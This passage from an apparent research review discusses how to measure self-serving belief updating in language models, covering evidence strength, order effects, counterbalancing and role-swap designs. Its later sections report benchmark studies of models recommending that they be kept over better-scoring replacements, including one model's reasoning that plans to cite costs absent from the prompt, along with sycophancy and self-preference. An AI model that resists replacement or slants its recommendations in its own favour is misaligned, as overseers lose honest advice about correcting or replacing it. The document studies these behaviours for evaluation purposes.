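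Language models are also sensitive to the form of evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses to see how firmly each model held its first estimate. A model that treats the evidence correctly gives the original 64 tosses four times the influence of the 16 new ones. The researchers calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth:

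worth of old evidence = number of new tosses × influence of old evidence / influence of new evidence

Nine open-weight models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts and then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

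In five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 16 new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave the counts as when it listed each toss. If an experiment summarised favourable test results but listed unfavourable ones, such a model could seem twice as responsive to good news as to bad news. Good and bad news also need to come in the same number of separate reports, since people underreact more when they see several signals at once.

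### Knowing the direction but not the size

Augenblick and colleagues explain why people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They use "signal strength" for the size of the log likelihood ratio, which already combines Griffin and Tversky's strength and weight. In their theory, someone who reads a good poll for a candidate knows that the candidate's chances have risen, but not by how much. The person then does three things:

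1. They make a rough estimate of the signal's strength.
2. They move that estimate towards the strength of a typical signal, because they know it is unreliable.
3. They update in the right direction by the resulting amount.

Weak signals therefore seem stronger than they are, and strong signals seem weaker. Under further assumptions about how strengths and errors vary, the average result follows a simple curve, where S is the true signal strength:

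perceived strength = k × S^β

Dividing both sides by S gives the responsiveness, γ = k × S^(β − 1). Under Bayes' rule, k and β are both 1, so γ is 1 for every signal. When β is below 1, γ falls as signals become stronger. In the theory, β is the share of variation in the logarithms of people's rough estimates that comes from real differences between signals rather than from error. If the two sources of variation are equally large, β is 0.5.

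Three experiments, each with 500 people, tested this prediction. In the first, participants saw one card and judged which of two decks it came from. The second repeated this task with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. In the third, basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after a player made or missed a shot, and their estimates were compared with those of a calculator based on past games.

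| Experiment | k | β | Where overreaction gives way to underreaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, equal priors | 0.88 | 0.76 | Signals that should move 50% to 64% |
| Cards, varied priors | 0.89 | 0.61 | Signals that should move 50% to 68% |
| Basketball | 0.40 | 0.41 | Around the third quarter of the game |

A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence than one near the start. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the correct weight. Basketball had the lowest β, perhaps because nobody told the fans how informative each shot was. Written reports about a model usually don't say how informative they are either, so results from card games may understate the weighting errors.

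In the card experiments, the pattern was stronger in people whose responsiveness varied more from question to question, as the theory predicts. Accounting for base-rate neglect barely changed the main results, so it didn't explain the pattern. Researchers don't yet know whether current frontier models show the same pattern.

### A false asymmetry from unequal signals

Suppose an agent has no stake in the answer and updates by its log likelihood ratio raised to the power 0.6, close to the β of 0.61 in the second experiment. A researcher shows it a favourable report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and an unfavourable one with a ratio of 4:

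| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 4 |
| Bayesian step in log odds | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Agent's step (Bayesian step to the power 0.6) | 0.58 | 1.22 |
| γ | 1.43 | 0.88 |

The agent seems far more responsive to good news, although it applies the same rule to both reports. If the favourable report were stronger, the agent would seem biased against itself by the same amount. If both reports had a ratio of 2.5, γ would be 1.04 for each.

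A neutral baseline removes this false gap only if its signals have the same strengths as the good and bad news. If the neutral trials all used a ratio of 2.5, they would show no gap, and the researcher would attribute the whole difference to self-interest.

The researcher could instead run neutral trials at many strengths, estimate k and β, and replace L in the regression with k × L^β. For this agent, both γs would then equal 1. But the correction is only as good as the curve's fit to the model, so it is safer to use equally strong signals from the start.

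### Four ways to match the evidence

**Stated error rates.** Urn draws have exact likelihood ratios, and so can a laboratory's reports about the model if the laboratory's accuracy is stated. But a single accuracy figure is not enough. Suppose the laboratory correctly identifies the better system 90% of the time when it is the model, but only 60% of the time when it is the rival. Its average accuracy is 75%, but a report favouring the model has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a report favouring the rival has a ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The prompt should therefore give both rates and make them equal, though the model may still not accept them.

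A researcher can turn good news into bad news by swapping the names of the model and its rival in the same text. If a report states that system A solved 31 of 40 tasks and system B solved 24, swapping A and B keeps the scores, number of tasks, format and wording the same. However, what the model knows about the names can still make one version stronger evidence than the other. For example, if the testing laboratory has a contract with the rival's developer, praise for the rival is weaker evidence than the same praise for the model. Invented names and a source with no connection to either system reduce this problem, but the prompt must then give the model a stake in one of the systems.

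**Blind judges.** Some evidence, such as a news story about one company, makes no sense with another name in it. The researcher can remove the names and ask people or other models how strong each story is. These judges may make the errors that Griffin and Tversky found, and rate five wins out of five well above 19 out of 33. They may also neglect the alternative hypothesis. In another experiment in Tversky's manuscript, 50 students saw a coin land heads nine times and tails three times, and estimated the probability that it was a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, the correct answer was 99.8%, but the median answer was only 80%.

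Judges should estimate how probable each story would be under each hypothesis, rather than rate how well it supports one of them. Including some items with known likelihood ratios would show how accurate the judges are. Pairing stories that receive the same rating is safer than correcting for differences between ratings, because the judges may underestimate those differences.

The researcher can ask the model how probable each report is under each hypothesis, as Atwell and colleagues did in *BASIL*, but its answers may already be self-serving. Inferring the strength of evidence from how much the model changes its beliefs has a similar weakness. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures each piece of evidence by the change it causes in a model's log odds, and cautions that a large change may reflect either useful evidence or indiscriminate overreaction.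 Matching good and bad news by this measure would remove any bias in the updates along with the difference in strength.

Asking for the likelihoods with the names hidden avoids part of this problem. Suppose a model gives both reports a likelihood ratio of 3 when the names are hidden, but gives them 4 and 2 when the names are shown. The researcher should use 3 to calculate the Bayesian step. The change to 4 and 2 is part of the effect under study, so the researcher should not correct for it.

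### News that carries no information

Good and bad news don't need to be matched in strength if neither carries new information. Zeng and Zhang tried a simple version of this in their clinical study. They added redundant evidence to patients' records, and the model's estimate stayed the same in 97% of cases. A researcher could likewise repeat praise or criticism that the model has already been given and see whether its estimate changes.

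Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed a more elaborate version for people, which works in three steps:

1. A participant estimates a number, such as the US murder rate in 2016, and chooses a value that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is their median.
2. A computer randomly selects True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. The selected source reports whether the correct number is above or below the participant's median.
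3. The participant, who doesn't know which source the computer selected, estimates the probability that it was True News.

A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from this message. True News reports "above" if the number is above the median, which the participant considers 50% likely. Fake News reports "above" if the number is below the median, also 50% likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. This result depends on using the median. If the two sources were equally likely at the start, someone who was 90% sure that the murder rate had risen would be right to give a 90% chance that a report of a rise came from True News.

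Because the log likelihood ratio is zero, conservatism, base-rate neglect and confirmation bias can't create a difference between the two messages either, and the design can't detect a difference between γ_fav and γ_unf. It detects a constant lean towards the preferred answer, as does the report from a laboratory that is right half the time. Thaler represents this lean as an extra signal in favour of what the person wants to believe.

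Thaler analysed answers from about 900 Americans who preferred one political party. They rated messages that favoured their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that opposed it. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics. Participants also put more trust in messages telling them they had outperformed other people, and this result is closer to the question of self-serving updating in models.

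Average trust on the political topics was 57%, so 50% would have been a poor benchmark for how much people trust messages without a motive. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted messages that favoured their party 3.7 percentage points more than messages on neutral questions, and messages that opposed it 4.8 points less.

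### Running Thaler's design on a model

A researcher could ask a model how many of 1,000 new programming tasks it would solve, then report that the correct number is above or below its answer. The main difficulty is that the stated number may not be the model's median. Suppose the model answers 600 but would, if asked separately, give a 55% chance that the correct number is higher. A Bayesian should then assign a 55% chance that the message came from True News after "above" and a 45% chance after "below". That 10-point gap is larger than Thaler's entire effect, although no motive caused it.

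Random errors in the stated medians matter less, because they mostly cancel out if they are equally common in both directions. A first answer that leans away from what the person wants to believe is a more serious problem, as Thaler points out. Training could cause this in a model by teaching it to speak modestly about its abilities. If the model says 600 but expects to solve more, it will have good reason to trust "above", and its modesty will look like self-serving updating. Overconfidence in the first answer would have the opposite effect and could hide a real bias.

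Some evidence suggests that models' stated numbers are unreliable in this way. When Li and colleagues varied the proportion of heads in a list of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss followed the change fairly closely (a slope of 0.74), but its stated estimate of future heads hardly changed (a slope of 0.02). The model is small and old, and the experiment didn't ask for medians, but the result shows that a model's stated estimate can differ greatly from what it predicts when asked another way.

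The researcher can check the model's stated median by asking it, in separate conversations, for the probability that the correct number is above 550, 600, 650 and so on. The threshold at which the answers average 50% can then replace the stated median. The number also needs many possible values, because Thaler's calculation assumes that the correct answer never exactly equals the median. A score out of 1,000 meets this condition much more closely than a score out of 10. Repeating the procedure for two unrelated systems would provide the neutral baseline.

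With these checks, the design looks practical for models. But a capable model may recognise the puzzle, work out that the message is uninformative and answer 50%. Asking the model to estimate the original number again is less likely to prompt that calculation. Thaler asked half of the participants for a second estimate, and they were more likely to move their guesses in the direction of the message when it favoured their party.

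## Does the order of the evidence create an asymmetry?

A test that always shows the good news last can make a language model with no stake in the news look self-serving, even if the good and bad news are equally strong. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of each signal's likelihood ratio to the log odds, and the sum is the same in any order, so if the signals are independent, any effect of their order is an error. Researchers call this error primacy when the model gives early evidence too much weight and recency when it gives late evidence too much weight.

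The order of the reports must carry no information. If a later report might have tested a newer version of the rival, a model could reasonably give that report more weight. The prompt should therefore state that all the tests used the same versions and that the reports appear in random order.

### How recency imitates self-interest

Suppose an agent with no stake in the outcome gives the latest report full weight and the earlier report half weight. It starts at 50% and sees one favourable and one unfavourable report, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the direction it supports. With equal weights, the two reports would cancel out.

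| Log odds | Good news first | Good news last |
|---|---|---|
| Good news adds | +0.55 | +1.10 |
| Bad news adds | −1.10 | −0.55 |
| Total | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| Final probability | 37% | 63% |

A researcher who always showed the good news last would estimate a γ of 1 for good news and 0.5 for bad news, a false gap of 0.5. Always showing the good news first would make the same agent seem biased against itself.

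This agent follows Grether's equation with a δ of 0.5 and a γ of 1. Its answer to the first report becomes its prior for the second, so when reports arrive one at a time, base-rate neglect gives the later ones more weight (recency). A δ above 1 would produce primacy. A neutral baseline removes the false gap only if its reports come in the same order as those in the trials with a stake and the order effect is equally large in both.

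### Hogarth and Einhorn's model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a different explanation for recency in people. In their sequential adjustment model, each piece of evidence moves the current belief:

new belief = old belief + w × s

Here s is the strength of the new evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). The weight w is proportional to the room left above the old belief when the evidence is in favour, and to the old belief itself when the evidence is against. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, because evidence against lowers a high belief more than a low one.

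Suppose w equals the available room, and the agent starts at 0.50. Good news with a strength of 0.5 raises its belief to 0.75, and equally strong bad news then lowers it to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. But if both pieces are good news, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, the agent reaches 0.80 in either order. The model therefore predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

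Experiments reported in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the prediction about mixed evidence. People showed recency even after training, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

More recent work suggests that many people don't make this error. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave people four equally informative signals, three that agreed and one that conflicted, and varied when the conflicting signal appeared. Only a quarter to a third of participants showed order effects. These participants overreacted when the conflicting signal came last, and their final probabilities were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier. Some ended up favouring the state that the evidence as a whole opposed.

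Showing a model only one report per conversation avoids order effects, but researchers who want to study mixed evidence have to deal with them.

### Order effects in language models

Language models can acquire order effects from their design and training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which studied how models recall items from a list, attributes recency to training that rewards retrieving recent information, and primacy largely to models processing text from left to right.

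There is evidence of both effects in judgements too. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models 100 observations from a die or another random source. The models' predictions fitted a version of Bayes' rule that gradually discounts old evidence, and the instruction-tuned models discounted it more. However, the source changed halfway through, so some discounting was sensible.

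*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found instead that earlier evidence had more influence. Models read the same balanced set of documents in two orders, and they stayed closer to their original belief when the documents supporting it came first.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tested the effect of evidence order using transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The researchers divided each trial into pieces of evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each piece pointed to guilt. Another model played the court, saw the evidence over three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. The most incriminating evidence came first in one condition and last in the other.

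All six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which the researchers say violates the Bayesian prediction. They call the pattern a primacy bias and compare it with motivated updating, in which people discount evidence that contradicts a position they have already taken.

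But the model playing the court has no stake in the verdict, since its only goal is to decide correctly. Even the paper's formula for motivated updating pulls beliefs towards the prior, whatever that is, rather than towards an outcome the decision-maker wants. So the same pattern in a test about the model itself would not establish self-interest.

The explanation is also uncertain. A model that discounted late evidence should barely change its verdict when weak evidence arrives late. A sharp fall would make more sense if the model averaged the strength of the evidence, as the students in Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment seemed to do, instead of adding it up. The fall could also be correct if the late evidence pointed to innocence.

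The two orders can be compared fairly only after the final round, when the court has seen the same evidence in both. When told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials after the first round in one condition and 22% in the other, but a perfect Bayesian would also have shown a gap at that point.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found much smaller effects in newer models. The researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or last among ten biological findings; the other nine were neutral. The table shows how much higher the model's final log odds were when the strong result came first than when it came later.

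| Model | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | +0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.06 |

The order effect for GPT-5.6 Sol is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to late evidence, but this shifts a probability near 50% by only about 1.5 percentage points. These results are good evidence that position alone has little effect on these two models. They don't show how the models respond when good and bad news conflict, the case in which Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts the largest effect.

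### BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, followed models' beliefs as evidence accumulated over many turns. They tested seven open-weight models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of task:

- **Estimating an unknown quantity.** The model sees 100 flips of a biased coin and repeatedly gives the probability that the next flip will be heads. The Bayesian answer is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so 75 heads in 100 flips gives 74.5%.
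- **Using a hidden fact to make a prediction.** The model sees 50 film ratings by one person, infers which of four types of viewer the person is and predicts their rating of another film.
- **Allowing for how someone presents the evidence.** In one version, a person describes a social conflict, sometimes defensively or with self-blame, and the model predicts whether Reddit users blamed that person. In the other, a patient who may exaggerate or play down symptoms describes them, and the model judges how urgent the case is.

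In the coin task, models usually updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident.

Larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. The researchers measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 to 100. From the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for viewer types but rose from 28 to 53 for film ratings. Some distance was unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.

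The medical task showed a similar gap between inference and prediction. The best models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true communication style by the middle of the conversation, but they still struggled to judge urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models treated 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

In the social task, models either only read the facts or discussed them with a simulated version of the person involved. Discussion made them less likely to blame that person. The bias was strongest early on, because most of the evidence against people who were at fault came late. As this evidence arrived, the bias shrank in larger models but tended to persist in smaller ones. The size of an asymmetry can therefore depend on when researchers ask for a probability, so they need to ask at the same points in favourable and unfavourable trials.

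BayesBench can't settle whether the order of evidence affected the models' beliefs about viewers, because the films always came in the same sequence.

### All at once or over several turns

The coin task also compared two ways of delivering evidence. Either a single prompt listed all the flips so far, or each flip arrived in its own message and the model's reply was always "Noted." Both formats included running totals of heads and tails, so the choice of format should have made no difference, but it did, especially for small models. The smallest Qwen model's average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten flips per message and 18 with all 100 in one message.

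Format can change a model's confidence even when it barely changes accuracy. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models clues either over several turns or in one summary. Accuracy differed by less than one point on average, but one model's probability that it had enough information fell from 63% to 13% when the clues came in a summary instead of over several turns. This is another reason to deliver good and bad news in the same format.

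Tasks can also differ in whether the model sees its earlier estimates. In BayesBench's coin task, the conversation didn't include them. In the film task, the model's latest guess about the viewer's type appeared before each new rating. The tasks are too different to isolate the effect of seeing the guess, but a visible answer can pull later answers towards it. If the answer is hidden, the model has to work from the evidence again each time.

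Researchers can avoid this pull by stating an updated prior in a new conversation, but Sarnoff's results suggest that this may not measure the same thing as updating over a sequence. Participants' answers were up to 15 percentage points more extreme when they updated from beliefs they had formed over several signals than when they updated from stated priors with the same values. A researcher could run the same comparison on a model before assuming the two methods are interchangeable. Short sequences are also safer, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updating became less Bayesian over long interactions.

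### Counterbalancing and testing for equal posteriors

Full counterbalancing means using every order equally often, both when the model has a stake and when it has none. Two reports have two possible orders. Four reports have 24, but only six are distinct if the two favourable reports are interchangeable and so are the two unfavourable ones.

With longer sequences, the researcher can rotate the reports so that each appears once in every position. Samanta and colleagues did this with multiple-choice answer options. They prove that averaging over the rotations cancels any preference for a position if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. Rotating reports similarly cancels position effects if each position gives a report a fixed weight. The contrast effect violates this condition because it makes a report's influence depend on the current belief, so using every pattern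 is better when there are few enough to test.

Counterbalancing also separates an order effect from a real bias. Suppose the agent in the first example now gives good news 10% more weight and bad news 10% less. It ends at 40.5% when the good news comes first and 67.1% when it comes last, or −0.38 and +0.71 in log odds. The average is +0.16, which comes from the bias because an unbiased agent would average zero. The order effect is half the difference between the two results, or 0.55. A researcher who tested only with the good news last would attribute the full 0.71 to self-interest.

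The researcher can also test for order effects directly by showing a model the same neutral evidence in different orders and checking whether its final probabilities are equal. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) measures how much the probabilities vary across 50 random orders. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) uses the average absolute difference between the probabilities from two random orders.

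Some variation would occur even if the order never changed, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) therefore repeats one order six times and subtracts this background rate:

order effect = rate of changed answers across orders − rate of changed answers when the order stays the same

If answers change 20% of the time when the evidence is reordered and 12% of the time when the same order is repeated, only 8 percentage points are due to order. The same subtraction works for the variance of log odds.

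Giving the same probability in every order is stronger evidence that order doesn't matter than choosing the same option. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that shuffling the early evidence didn't affect how often specially trained models made the Bayesian recommendation. But a model could make the same recommendation with 55% confidence in one order and 90% in another.

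Comparing only the first and last positions can also miss an order effect. One of the models trained for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* responded about equally to strong evidence in those two positions but less to the same evidence in the middle.

Equal good and bad news may not cancel out even after averaging over orders. The same researchers paired a supporting result with a constructed result of equal size in the opposite direction and averaged the two orders. They compared the pair's average effect with the sum of each result's effect alone. The two differed in log odds by 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.36 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.74 for Qwen3-30B without reasoning. A researcher who shows good and bad news together therefore needs both a balanced order and neutral trials with the same mixture.

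## What does exchanging the favourable outcome show?

A role swap shows whether a language model's answer depends on which outcome is good for it. The researcher gives the same model the same evidence twice, changing only whether the prompt identifies the model as system A or system B. Errors that come from the evidence occur both times, so subtracting one answer from the other removes them. The remaining difference is an effect of the role, which may be self-interest, but a model that treats the prompt as an instruction to argue one side would produce the same result.

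### Why the errors cancel

Suppose a laboratory reports on systems A and B, and the question is always how likely it is that A is better. Each update in log odds then has two parts:

update as A = movement due to the evidence + effect of being A

update as B = movement due to the evidence + effect of being B

The movement due to the evidence contains the Bayesian step and every generic error, such as conservatism, overreaction to weak signals or a weakness for confident wording. It is the same in both lines, so subtraction removes it:

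update as A − update as B = effect of being A − effect of being B

The swap is especially useful for news stories and other verbal evidence because the researcher doesn't need to know the likelihood ratio. Caution about harm also cancels out if the harmful outcome is the same in both roles.

The table below uses the model from the earlier worked example, with a responsiveness of 0.80 to good news, 0.55 to bad news and 0.70 without a stake. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The report favouring A is worded more persuasively, which adds 0.20 to the log odds of A in every role.

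| Change in the log odds that A is better | Report favours A | Report favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Model is A | +1.31 | −0.76 |
| Model is B | +0.96 | −1.11 |
| Model is neither | +1.17 | −0.97 |

Testing the model only as A would give a gap of 0.55 between good and bad news (1.31 against 0.76), while testing it only as B would give a gap of 0.15 (1.11 against 0.96). Comparing the two roles within either column gives the correct gap of 0.35, which is the difference of 0.25 in responsiveness multiplied by the log likelihood ratio of 1.39. After the report favouring A, being A adds 0.14 to the no-stake value and being B subtracts 0.21 from it, which together make up the gap.

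A constant lean of about 0.17 towards the model's own system would produce the same gap of 0.35 in both columns. Stronger reports can separate the two explanations. Raising the likelihood ratio from 4 to 16 doubles its logarithm, so a gap caused by a difference in responsiveness would grow to 0.69, while a gap caused by a constant lean would stay at 0.35.

The errors cancel only if the model starts from the same probability in both roles. Suppose it gives A a 60% chance when its role is A and a 40% chance when its role is B, and its prior weight δ is 0.8. Base-rate neglect then lowers the log odds of A by 0.08 in role A and raises them by 0.08 in role B. The update toward A is therefore 0.16 smaller in role A, as if the model responded less to good news. A regression with a δ term removes this difference if the researcher has measured the starting probability in each role.

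### A full design

A complete experiment varies four things independently:

| Factor | Settings | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | The model is A, B or neither | Confusing an effect of the stake with ordinary errors |
| Signal direction | The report favours A or B | A tendency to move more in one direction |
| Option label | A is called "Kestrel" and B "Merlin", or the reverse | A preference for one of the names |
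| Position | The prompt describes A first or second | A preference for the first or last option |

These settings combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of each report. The model should see each version in a separate conversation, since seeing both roles would reveal the purpose of the test. The researcher averages over labels and positions within each role before subtracting.

Labels and positions still matter in a role swap because they can change along with the stake. If the prompt always described the model's own system first, a preference for the first option would help A in one role and B in the other. Subtracting one role's result from the other's would then double the error instead of removing it.

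### The Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* applies the swap to decisions about replacing an AI system. Its Two-role Benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios, each with scores on three to five standard tests drawn from a pool of 25. The candidate always has the higher average, by up to 5 percentage points. The model decides whether the company should switch, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate, with the same scores each time. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when in that role but recommends switching when in the candidate's role.

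The rates for 23 models ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and 13 models exceeded 40%. Neighbouring versions could differ greatly, as GPT-5.1 Chat (20.3%) and GPT-5.2 Chat (61.3%) did. General ability did not predict the rate well, since some models that scored high on a hard science test had high rates, and so did some that scored low.

More reasoning usually lowered the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 69.8% with low reasoning effort, 54.8% with medium and 37.9% with high. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning cut its rate from 85.6% to 41.6%. But a reasoning-focused version of DeepSeek V3.2 had a slightly higher rate than the standard version, at 44.2% against 39.9%. The models may also have recognised the test when they reasoned. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition in two models, neither model's rate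 rose.

The rate has no correction for random answers. A model that flipped a coin in each role would keep the old system when deployed and recommend the switch as the candidate in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of scenarios. It would make the opposite reversal, accepting replacement when deployed but declining to replace the old system as the candidate, equally often. Subtracting the opposite reversal therefore gives random answers a net score of zero. The net score also has a simple meaning:

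net score = share of scenarios in which the model keeps the old system when deployed − share in which it keeps it as the candidate

The researchers acknowledge the 25% figure but compare models with an ideal of zero, and they call the opposite reversal extremely rare. Their breakdown for six models mostly supports this:

| Model | Self-preserving reversal (%) | Opposite reversal (%) | Net score |
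|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 76.6 | 0.1 | 76.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 75.9 | 0.8 | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8 | 0.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2 | 1.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7 | 23.7 | −20.0 |

The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the lowest rate of the 23 models, even though its decisions depended on its role in more than a quarter of the scenarios, usually to its own disadvantage. The correction could also matter for models without a published breakdown, such as GPT-5 Nano, whose rate of 28.5% might reflect a real bias or nearly random answers.

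The researchers suggest that Claude's low rate may reflect deference. In another test, they gave models their real names and published test scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the deployed system, it accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the challenger, even when the challenger had lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%.

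### How much of the resistance is ordinary caution?

Keeping an old system can be sensible when the improvement is small, because switching takes effort. As the benchmark's neutral arbiter, judging two systems unconnected to itself, the same model also often kept the old system when the performance gap was small.

For gpt-oss-20b, the published figures can be used to roughly separate caution from the effect of the role. The model kept the old system in 57.7% of scenarios when deployed and in 3.8% as the candidate. Its decisions as the candidate matched the arbiter's in 81% of scenarios, so the arbiter must have kept the old system in about 15% to 23%. Ordinary caution can therefore explain less than half of the deployed system's refusals. Of the net score of 53.9, about 35 to 43 points come from keeping the old system more often than the arbiter when deployed, and 11 to 19 points come from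 keeping it less often than the arbiter as the candidate.

The paper's graph for this model shows that the arbiter mostly sided with the deployed role at small gaps. About half of all scenarios have gaps below two points, but the arbiter kept the old system in at most 23% of scenarios, so it must have done so mainly at the very smallest gaps.

The researchers conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the deployed role. Converting their agreement scores to percentages shows that this varies by model:

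| Model | Deployed role agrees with arbiter | Candidate role agrees with arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 32% | 87% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 68% | 74% |

For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, both roles differ from the arbiter by similar amounts. The figures for Qwen3-8B also conflict with its published rate. If one role agrees with the arbiter in 22% of scenarios and the other in 81%, the two roles must disagree in at least 59%. The self-preservation rate is only 41.6%, so the opposite reversal would have to occur in at least 17% of scenarios. The agreement scores may instead come from runs without reasoning, where the self-preservation rate of 85.6% would be consistent with them.

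The prompts also differ in more than the stake. Those for the deployed and candidate roles use separate pools of wording, and the model's own scores always come before the other system's. One deployed prompt includes the instruction to "speak as the system described", and some questions are about whether the company should "fight to retain" the system. Averaging over many templates reduces the influence of any one phrase but can't remove a consistent difference between the pools.

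One published example shows why the benchmark's choices can't be used to measure beliefs. The deployed model's reasoning states that the new system is better on all four tests, then includes a plan to mention "stability, interpretability, and integration costs", none of which were in the prompt. The model read the scores correctly and still recommended itself. To study updating, a researcher would need to ask the model, before and after each set of scores, for the probability that the new system is better.

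### Separating social pressure from evidence

Research on sycophancy faces a similar problem. Atwell and colleagues applied their three conditions (no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's opinion) to questions about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

In some models, a third party's opinion had most of the effect that the user's opinion had. With direct questions, the user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log odds by 0.398 compared with no opinion, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 60%. A third party's opinion raised them by 0.323, so only 0.075 came from the user being the source, a difference of less than two percentage points at 50%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect and the user's had a large one.

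The subtraction could underestimate or overestimate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so the third-party condition could contain some sycophancy, which would be subtracted too. The remainder could also include some legitimate updating if the model has reason to think the user knows more than a stranger.

The study also shows why total error is a poor measure of bias. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had updated too far, agreeing with the user raised its typical error by 0.032 on a 0-to-1 probability scale. When it had updated too little, agreeing lowered the error by 0.091, partly because this group contains only answers that were too low and then rose. Self-interest can also lower error. In the worked example, the model's stake moves its answer after good news from 72.5% to 75.2%, closer to the correct 80%. A researcher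 who looked only at accuracy on good news would conclude that the stake had improved the model's reasoning.

### What makes a stake the model's own?

A role swap relies on the assumption that telling a model which system it is gives it a stake in that system. The experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* support this. When GPT-4o matched "GPT" and "Gemini" with good and bad words without a system prompt giving its name, its answers favoured GPT 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 94% when a system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini.

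The effect also appeared in product ratings, where testing only one role would have hidden it. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the safety of two medical chatbots, one powered by Gemini and the other by Claude, on a seven-point scale. When the prompt correctly told the model that it was Gemini, it rated the Claude-powered chatbot 0.14 points higher, which looks like a bias against itself. When the prompt told it that it was Claude, the difference grew to 0.38 points. The model preferred the Claude-powered chatbot in both roles, but being told it was Claude shifted the difference by 0.24 points in Claude's favour.

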